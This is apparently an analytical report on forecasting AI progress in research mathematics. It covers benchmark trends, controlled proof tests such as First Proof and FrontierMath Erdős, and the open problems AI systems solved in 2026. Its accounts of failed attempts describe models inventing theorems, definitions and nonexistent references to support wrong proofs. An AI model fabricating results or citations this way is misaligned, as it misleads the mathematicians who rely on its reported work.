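|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1 | 2% | not yet created |
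| October 2025 | 1 | 29% | 13% |
| December 2025 | 1 | 40% | 19% |
| March 2026 | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | 2 | 94% | 98% |

The October figure for Tier 4 comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the June figures from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the final 98% from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On 12 September GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

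### A worked example

The record score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40% in December 2025, an average of 2.9 points a month. At the end of 2025, a forecaster extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted 66% nine months later. The straight line can't hold for long, because it would put the score at 107% three years after launch.

A better curve has to flatten out near 100%. Forecasters often get one by converting scores to log-odds. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. For FrontierMath the calculation goes as follows:

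- The score of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89.
- The score of 40% has log-odds of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.
- The rise of 3.48 over 13 months comes to about 0.268 a month.
- Nine more months add 2.41, which brings the log-odds to 2.0.
- Converting back, 1/(1 + *e*⁻²·⁰) is 88%.

Todd (2026) reports an observed score of 94% in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The straight-line extrapolation missed that score by 28 percentage points and the log-odds extrapolation by 6.

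Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to thinking in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%. Log-odds behave almost the same way at low scores. Models that have gone from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can therefore seem stuck when they are improving rapidly.

The 88% depends heavily on where the line starts. In December 2024, a month after the benchmark came out, OpenAI announced a far higher score for its model o3. Binksmith and colleagues entered it as 24%, their best guess after allowing for o3's uncertain cost. A log-odds line from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40% a year later gives only 54% for September 2026. This line made a fast trend look slow because it mixed two kinds of test. OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists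 reasons why such results might differ from Epoch's, including more computing power and a different set of problems.

Even with consistent tests, a forecaster can't tell from two data points whether a recent spurt will last. In early 2025, Todd wasn't sure whether the previous year's faster progress would continue or slow to the older rate. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster rate held.

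### When the test itself is wrong

In October 2025 Epoch made 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath to estimate how much of the benchmark the models of the time could solve. One run solved 29% of the problems. The share solved at least once rose to 35% after two runs, 43% after eight and 46% after 32. The gains kept shrinking, so more runs would probably not have taken GPT-5 past 50%. Epoch also gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

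Pooling the runs of every model brought the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI guessed that this share would level off below 70% even with unlimited runs. Epoch thought at most 10% of the problems were faulty, so about 20% seemed to be sound but too hard for the models.

A June 2026 audit found that the true share of faulty problems was much higher, at 42%. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, so only 172 of the original 300, or 57%, had been sound. Models had solved the same share, which is partly a coincidence, because a slightly faulty problem can still have the right answer on file. But errors in the test probably caused most of the apparent ceiling. In one of the public problems, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had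 meant to ask a different one.

The jump from 50% in March to 87% in June therefore reflects both new models and a repaired test. Epoch found that scores were higher across the board on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. An earlier, smaller break in the series came in November 2025, when Epoch let models write ten times as much before answering. GPT-5's score had risen from 25% to 29% with the higher limit.

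To see how much the errors could matter for the worked example, suppose, as an extreme case, that no model could score on a faulty problem. Scores of 2% and 40% on all the problems would then be 3.5% and 70% on the sound ones, and the log-odds line would give 98% for September 2026 instead of 88%. The observed score of 94% lies between the two. The method therefore holds up reasonably well, but a forecaster who got 88% from the uncorrected scores was a little lucky to come so close.

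The errors also make it hard to score Epoch's official forecast that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Models comfortably met this forecast on the corrected test. On the original test, the record was 50% in March, and 70% may have been close to impossible because a model would have needed credit on many faulty problems. Forecasts about a benchmark need to specify how they will be resolved if its owners change it.

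Counting the problems that any model has ever solved gave useful warning over short periods. By January 2026 models had together solved 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 35%, and by March GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on its own. Once a model can find a solution occasionally, developers can usually make it do so more reliably. But the count can't be used to forecast three years ahead, because it covers only what existing models can do. In October 2025 it suggested a limit below 70%, and models passed it within eight months.

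Choosing the level is no easier. The score of human experts is a natural candidate, but it isn't clear what that score is. In *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch took results from a competition between human teams and adjusted them for difficulty. The average team scored around 30% after the adjustment, and the score was 52% if a problem counted as solved when any team solved it. Epoch wasn't convinced by its adjustment, which would also have given OpenAI's o4-mini about 37% when its real score was 19%. If the 30% figure is taken at face value, models overtook the average team in late 2025. That was about when AI became a useful assistant to mathematicians, and almost a year before it solved a Millennium problem.

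### Time horizons

A forecaster can avoid the 100% ceiling by measuring the length of tasks instead of the share of problems solved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. It also reports an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter and reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd.

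In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) instead puts it at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR has since moved to new and harder tasks, but the horizon has clearly grown faster than the old trend.

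Over three years, a seven-month doubling time gives about 5.1 doublings (36/7), which multiplies task length by about 35. A 3.6-month doubling time gives ten doublings, which multiplies it by 1,024. Starting from 27 hours, the slower rate leads to tasks of just under six months at the end of 2029 and the faster one to tasks of nearly 14 years, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

A doctoral project lies between these. If it takes four years of full-time work, or 8,000 hours, the horizon reaches it after about 30 months at the faster rate and 57 months at the slower one. Only the first date falls within a three-year forecast. Nobody can yet check either calculation against real tasks of that length, because measuring how long people take to complete them would take years.

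### Does human working time measure mathematical difficulty?

The doctoral example assumes that a mathematical project is hard for AI in proportion to the time it takes a person. The events of November 2026 make this doubtful. Models then had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about a day to a few days, but in the same month AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A forecaster who treated the hypothesis as a task of many thousands of hours would have expected a proof years later.

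Software work remained hard for models in ways that benchmarks didn't capture. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks that Epoch's staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model's abilities in software and mathematics can also differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but scored only 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A model's software horizon is therefore a rather weak guide to its mathematical ability.

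A deeper problem is that nobody knows how long open questions take to solve. METR can time a person who finishes a task, but nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the 167 years since it was posed measure only how long people have failed to prove it. Some of that work produced theories that an eventual proof could use, and some led nowhere. If people have overlooked a short route to a proof, the time they spent doesn't tell us how long that route would take.

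Human time also includes time spent on work that is easy for a model, such as learning the techniques of a neighbouring field. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, whereas an open problem has to be solved only once, and Lean can identify the one correct proof among the attempts. Real jobs usually have no such check, which may be one reason the models in Hong's test did so badly while others were settling famous conjectures.

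Working time is still a fair guide to how hard a problem will be for models if people have already solved it, but it fails for unsolved problems. FrontierMath problems take experts hours or days, and in March 2026 the best model solved half of those in Tiers 1 to 3. Riemann-Bench, another benchmark, used problems that had taken their authors weeks, and the best models solved 6% of them. These results are roughly what one would expect if problems that take people longer are also harder for models.

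### From known answers to new results

Riemann-Bench, which Surge AI released in April 2026, has 25 problems from the research of professors, graduate students and Olympiad medallists with doctorates. Two experts who hadn't seen the author's solution had to solve each problem and reach the same answer. Models could search the literature, run code and reason at any length, and each had 100 attempts at every problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each averaged 6% over all attempts, and the other five models averaged between 2% and 4%.

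In one failed attempt, a model had to count the essentially different algebraic objects of a certain kind, built from infinite series whose exponents can be any real numbers. An expert estimated that a person would need 40 to 50 hours. The model replaced the theory in the question with an unsuitable one, invented a theorem to support it, credited the theorem to a nonexistent reference, and arrived at 2²⁹⁹. The argument looked well organized throughout. Garre and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly and concluded that research mathematics was still largely beyond the models.

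That conclusion quickly went out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. In June the best model correctly answered six or seven of the ten research questions in the second *First Proof* batch, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). By the beginning of August OpenAI had released solutions, each costing under $2,000, to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes OpenAI's much larger release in October.

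Better models explain some of this, since Riemann-Bench tested several that were already a generation old. But a low score on Riemann-Bench was never strong evidence that AI couldn't find new results, because the score is an average over problems that someone else chose, and finding new results takes only a few successes. A company that solves 1% of 1,000 open problems has ten theorems to announce. Willison (2026), writing about *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

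High scores, on the other hand, can overstate research ability. Benchmark problems, like Olympiad problems, have known answers. FrontierMath's grading program only compares the model's answer with a stored value, so a model that spots the right number from a pattern gets full credit without knowing why it is right. An open problem usually requires a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but solved 3% of Bloom's open Erdős problems.

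AI could solve problems with known answers before it could find new results, but the gap was much shorter than many people expected. Todd thought models might master problems like those in FrontierMath well before they had new insights. But the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 reached 88% in June 2026, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months later. The warning from MATH was far longer, since models were already scoring around 90% on it in 2024. The delay between a high score and real research depends on how close the benchmark is to research, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately for each benchmark.

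Because FrontierMath is saturated, forecasters need another trend to extrapolate, such as how often mathematicians report using AI in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. This measure follows real research and can't saturate in the same way as a fixed list of problems, but a rise that steep may partly reflect authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. The survey also found that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. That share is a closer measure of research ability and would be worth tracking, though it would still miss any mathematics that AI companies publish outside the usual channels.

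## Controlled tests on unpublished and open problems

Two projects in 2026 tested whether AI systems could prove statements that had no published proof, whereas FrontierMath checks only final answers. First Proof uses questions that mathematicians have solved but not published, and FrontierMath Erdős uses conjectures that nobody had settled when the test began. Both are small, but they measure success rates under known conditions, which company announcements rarely do.

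### What a fair test needs

OpenAI's October 2026 release of new results shows why the conditions matter. It covered 372 problems, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000. The success rate was therefore about 9%, or 6% counting only the results OpenAI describes as full solutions. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

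Adamczewski and Bloom draw four conditions for a fair test from a lecture by Tao. The list of problems must be fixed in advance, and the results on all of them reported, including the failures. The budget, including the number of attempts, must be public. Nobody may help the model, because an expert's hint can contain the key idea. The solutions must not already be in the model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add that all systems should attempt the same problems, to show which model was the first able to solve them.

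The condition about training data is the hardest to meet, because there is no clear boundary between copying a solution and combining known methods in a new way, which is often legitimate research. Testing a model on open problems rules out copying a complete solution, but solving one doesn't necessarily require a new idea, since even a famous problem may need only a small change to an old method.

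### First Proof in February

Eleven mathematicians organized the first batch of First Proof, and ten of them each contributed a question from their own unpublished work. The fields ranged from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. The organizers published the questions with encrypted answers in early February 2026, and anyone could attempt the questions for about a week before the answers were released on 13 February.

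In the organizers' own trials, the best public models solved two of the ten problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Outsiders who had several public models check one another's work solved only one more. OpenAI's unreleased model appeared to solve five, and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. Together, the two systems solved as many as eight, at least in part.

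OpenAI at first believed it had solved a sixth problem, but changed its mind after the organizers published their commentary. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training that week and solved two of the problems before the others, so the five solutions came from different versions of it.

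In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the blogger siliconreckoner objected that OpenAI's suggestions broke the project's rules against human input. Abouzaid and colleagues later wrote that they hadn't enforced any rules or graded the answers in this batch. OpenAI conceded that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation requires.

The proofs were also hard to check. Aletheia produced two versions of its answer to question 7, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the faulty version to test an AI proof checker. The paper first shortened the proof and spelled out an assumption that experts take for granted, because the checker might otherwise have objected to something other than the fatal error.

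The public models' answers in the organizers' trials show how a question can fail as a test. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a detailed proof. Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a certain long-run behaviour. Her question ruled out as trivial a standard recipe that works for any such behaviour, but the models used it. The best answer to Tamara Kolda's question was more efficient than her own, but she then found its main idea in an existing paper, which the model hadn't cited.

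### First Proof in June

The organizers ran the second batch themselves. They turned down offers to test an internal model, according to Harvard FAS, and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each question, with no human input. The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. A harness is software that calls AI models many times, for example to split up a problem and check the work.

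The mathematicians who supplied the questions had proofs of at most eight pages, and recorded in advance how new and difficult they thought their solutions were. They agreed not to discuss the questions with AI beforehand, except in trials where the provider kept no data. In those trials, several models spent up to 30 minutes on each question, and none solved any of the final ten. The organizers discarded two other candidate questions because AI systems had found results in the literature that quickly settled those questions. The scores therefore probably understate how well AI would do on a typical unpublished lemma.

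Thirty experts graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee trusted an expert to fix it without anyone checking the fix. A correct proof passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, received passing marks on six questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness each passed five, and Princeton's Momus, which had technical trouble, passed one. ProofCouncil had no answer to a seventh question because OpenAI's service failed during the run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main component, answered that question almost flawlessly, so the organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too. That possibility, and Howlett's statement that some answers were close to the pass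 mark, are reasons to give ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven".

Running all ten questions cost $117 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $3,186 with ProofCouncil and $4,799 with UCLA's harness. UCLA's harness was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost about 40 times as much as the model alone for the same number of passes.

Many of the failures came at the hardest step. Larry Guth's question concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported proof cited an equivalent theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem. On a question about a randomly driven equation, the same model treated a result that holds almost everywhere as though it held everywhere, an error that a non-expert would have trouble finding. On another question, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and worked from it.

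The systems did best when a question resembled published work. Richard Schwartz adapted his own theorem about paper Möbius bands so that nobody could apply it directly. Three systems solved his question, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. But ProofCouncil solved the question about the random equation using a different method from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated that answer essentially flawless.

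The contributors' notes on difficulty also make it possible to check whether human working time predicts what AI finds hard.

| Question | Human effort, as the contributors describe it | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry (Guth) | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong doctoral student | 0 of 4 |
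| Random equation | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The questions that people answered fastest were also the easiest for AI, but among those that took people more than a few days, human working time was unrelated to difficulty for AI. Six questions are too few to establish this pattern, and the contributors measured their time loosely. Still, two people took months to answer the lattice question and two AI systems took less than a day, so human working time can be a poor guide to difficulty for AI even on problems that people have solved.

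### First Proof in October

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten questions, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every question was solved by at least one system. The cost fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model.

Of the other three systems, MerLean solved four problems, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, so a system with a harness can score lower than its base model alone.

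The organizers now scored correctness from −1 to 1 to discourage wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should answer only when it has a better than even chance of being right. Siege withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. This matters for research because mathematicians waste less time on a system that reports when it has no proof.

Two sets of ten questions are too few to measure how much the systems improved between June and October. A system with a 60% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly has an expected score of 6, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 1.5. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so OpenAI's rise from five to seven could be luck. The longer proofs and lower costs still suggest that the improvement was real.

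First Proof found that the leading systems cited earlier work much better than before, but their citations and writing were still weaker than their mathematics. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative scores for exposition.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom required proofs in Lean for the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so no referees were needed. A system must prove the conjecture or its negation, and a program checks that the proof is valid and matches the official statement exactly. The systems had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

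GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and versions 5 and 5.1 of Anthropic's Claude Fable all scored 0%. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. The model also solved a third conjecture, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

That third conjecture dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and their largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, and its largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any positive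 fraction, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with much larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. It solved the original two on every attempt (six of six and four of four). Of the 63 it never solved, 56 received a total of 172 full attempts. If the chance of success had averaged even 2% per attempt, the model would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one. Most of the list was therefore far beyond this model's ability, and repeating the attempts a few more times would not have changed that.

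Two months later, by 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. Epoch keeps outside solutions separate from its scores, partly because future models may learn the published proofs in training.

Epoch AI has another test on open problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which doesn't need Lean. Solutions are concrete objects, such as a curve with a rare property, that are hard to find but that a computer program can check. According to *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch sorts the problems into tiers of significance because AI had already solved open problems of very uneven importance.

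This design excludes most open problems because they ask for a general proof. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might score only 60–90%. In July it removed two problems because their checking programs couldn't reliably recognize a correct answer. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI is the only buyer of access to these programs, which could give OpenAI's systems an advantage if it uses them in training or to search for solutions.

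### How 3% fits with the famous proofs

Epoch published GPT-6 Astra's 3% result in the same month that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Much of the contrast comes from the choice of problems. Companies announce the problems they solve. Even so, OpenAI's October release had a full-solution rate of 6%, and at that rate a system would solve only four of Bloom's 68 problems. Bloom also chose from the Erdős problems that were still open in August, after many people had tried AI on the collection, so the easier ones had already been solved.

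The models also differed. OpenAI's October results came from an internal frontier model, and the jump from five solved conjectures to 17 in two months suggests that this model was considerably stronger than the version of GPT-6 Astra that Epoch tested. First Proof's first batch had already shown a similar gap, where the best public models produced two solutions and each company's internal system produced five or six.

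The demand for Lean proofs probably also lowered the score. A correct argument may depend on standard results missing from Mathlib, which the model then has to formalize within its budget. By 10 October, 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. Some of the others may have needed only more time, so this doesn't show how many of OpenAI's results a Lean requirement would have excluded.

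Budget seems to matter less than expected. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, a range that includes Epoch's $300. OpenAI has used far more computing on single problems, with as many as 10,000 agents at once, and no controlled test has run at a similar scale.

### What the tests leave out

In these tests, a person has already decided what to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues took most of the first batch from lemmas in larger works, and they note that identifying such lemmas as the crucial steps takes significant effort. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's view that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A system could therefore solve all ten questions in a batch without being able to write any of the papers they came from.

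Sucharit Sarkar, who supplied the topology question from June, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the object and that its properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. All four systems passed, which showed that they could understand a new definition. That ability is useful, but the question did not test whether they could invent a definition themselves.

Lean-based tests also miss some progress that mathematicians value. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, although experts might accept that as the best available answer for now. Someone also has to work out the ideas in an accepted Lean proof. Bloom has written informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, and for the 1931 problem he found a more natural way to see the argument than the model's.

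### What each result implied at the time

In February, companies' internal systems were solving two or three times as many research questions as public models. A forecaster who assumed that public models usually catch up within months would have expected one to solve about half of such a batch soon. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so in June, on questions with somewhat longer proofs.

After the June results, Howlett's article gave AI a "C–", and Nature reported that the models hadn't matched top mathematicians. For forecasting, it is more useful to compare ProofCouncil with the model inside it. The harness showed what the model could do with much more computing, which suggested what a better model might soon do for less money. In October, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven questions for $36, about as many as ProofCouncil had solved in June for more than $3,000. This has happened only once, so it supports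 a guess about the next few months more than one about 2029.

In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the same two of the 68 conjectures on every attempt, while four slightly older models had failed on both. A forecaster could infer that models had just begun to solve problems of this difficulty and should have expected the number to rise, though perhaps not to 17 by the end of October. The 3% score alone was easy to misread as slow progress, and it is statistically hard to distinguish from 0%, because a system that solves 3% of such conjectures on average would still have about a 13% chance of solving none of 68.

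By 14 October, the best systems were close to saturating First Proof. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that AI would soon handle most well-posed questions with proofs of a dozen pages, but the result gave little evidence about longer projects. It gave more evidence about who would have this ability. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems, and referees judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. For mathematicians who depend on open-weight models, a forecast based on the best systems would have been at least ten months too early.

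## Open problems that AI systems solved in 2026

AI systems disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026 and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by December. Most of the year's results came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose the problems, the amount of computing and the date of publication, whereas outsiders fixed the conditions of the controlled tests in advance. Computers have checked most of the famous proofs, so the theorems are hardly in doubt. It is harder to establish how often the models failed and how much people helped them.

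### May to August

The first famous result of the year concerned the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this on 20 May, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. It found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*¹⁺ᵟ such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Even if δ is tiny, this exceeds the grid's count once *n* is large enough.

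eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model produced the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, so people had supplied the question. By the start of August, OpenAI could list five later papers that built on the result. In one, Bloom and three co-authors disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which held that any finite set of numbers must produce nearly the maximum possible number of either different sums or different products. Five papers in ten weeks suggest that experts understood the argument, whereas they don't yet understand some of the later proofs.

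In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced on social media that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Understanding AI. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It says that such a map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which describes how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere, and its polynomial inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

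A counterexample to this conjecture is hard to find but easy to check. Anyone with algebra software can compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Claude's counterexample is in higher dimensions, so it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists two more conjectures announced as false in late July: a 30-year-old one about flows in networks and James Clerk Maxwell's 153-year-old one about electric fields.

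On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. One was on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only point in its interior with whole-number coordinates. In the plane the maximum area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The model found the maximum in every dimension. It also constructed the first known group that is not "sofic", which means roughly that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it, and improved the known limits on how densely spheres can pack.

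According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing used to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. noze notes that a reader who trusts Lean only has to compare twelve formal statements with the intended theorems, instead of reading 249 pages. At that point only AI agents had reviewed the results, and peer review had not begun.

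The $200 excludes failed attempts. OpenAI hadn't said how many there were, but theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is right, the success rate was about 2%. If each failure also cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per result.

That month the security expert Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, wrote that AI's results were either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or applications of known techniques where experts had overlooked them. This was a fair description of the results so far, but October's results fit it less well.

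### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes over time:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

*p* is the pressure, *ν* is the fluid's viscosity and *f* is an outside force, such as stirring. The Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time. OpenAI's proof, published on 8 September, constructs a smooth force that makes the speed infinite. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem allows such a force, so the proof counts as an answer.

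OpenAI used far more computing than it had in August. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that there were 10,000 AI agents, and *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, also in Live Science, reports that they took 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) cites earlier reporting that OpenAI spent millions on the problem. A computer has checked the proof.

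Tristan Buckmaster (New York University) and Levent Alpöge (Anthropic) had been working on a rival proof. According to the second Live Science article, Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

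If OpenAI's account is right, its agents found the method and carried it out, which clearly reaches the second threshold, solving open problems that people pose. If Buckmaster's is right, people found the method and the agents did the rest, so the result falls between the first and second thresholds. Even then, finishing such a proof in under four days was far beyond what any AI system could do a year earlier.

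On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger theorem, in which the force *f* is zero. A force can be designed to drive the fluid towards infinite speed, but here the fluid gets there by itself. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Tao's blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* describes both proofs as heavily AI-assisted, and both have versions that a computer can check. Experts directed this work, so it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

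### What OpenAI released in October

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results from an internal model. Its announcement gives no figure, and reports put the number at 372, 377, 706 or 722. The collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, one per problem. The computer scientist Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, calls these groups families and counts 73 papers in the 40 families on theoretical computer science.

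The other two figures are harder to explain. Williams mentions 706 "significant results", which is close to the number of papers, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives 377, which is close to the number of families. Both figures probably come from counting the same collection at a different time or in a different way. The right figure for a success rate is 372, because it counts problems, as does OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 for the model's attempts.

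| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Solved in full, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 63% of 372 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of 372 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% of 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 42% of 372 |
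| Papers withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.4% of 722 |
| Papers repaired by 10 October | 14 | 2% of 722 |

Leech and colleagues count only a fifth of the results as counterexamples, so most of the release falls outside the first of Schneier's two categories. Many of the rest may still belong in the second, since a general proof can also use known techniques in a new way.

Almost all the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI says that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, from which Leech and colleagues estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem solved in full. The true figure could be higher, because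 a model that finds no proof may use up its whole budget, while a successful one can stop early.

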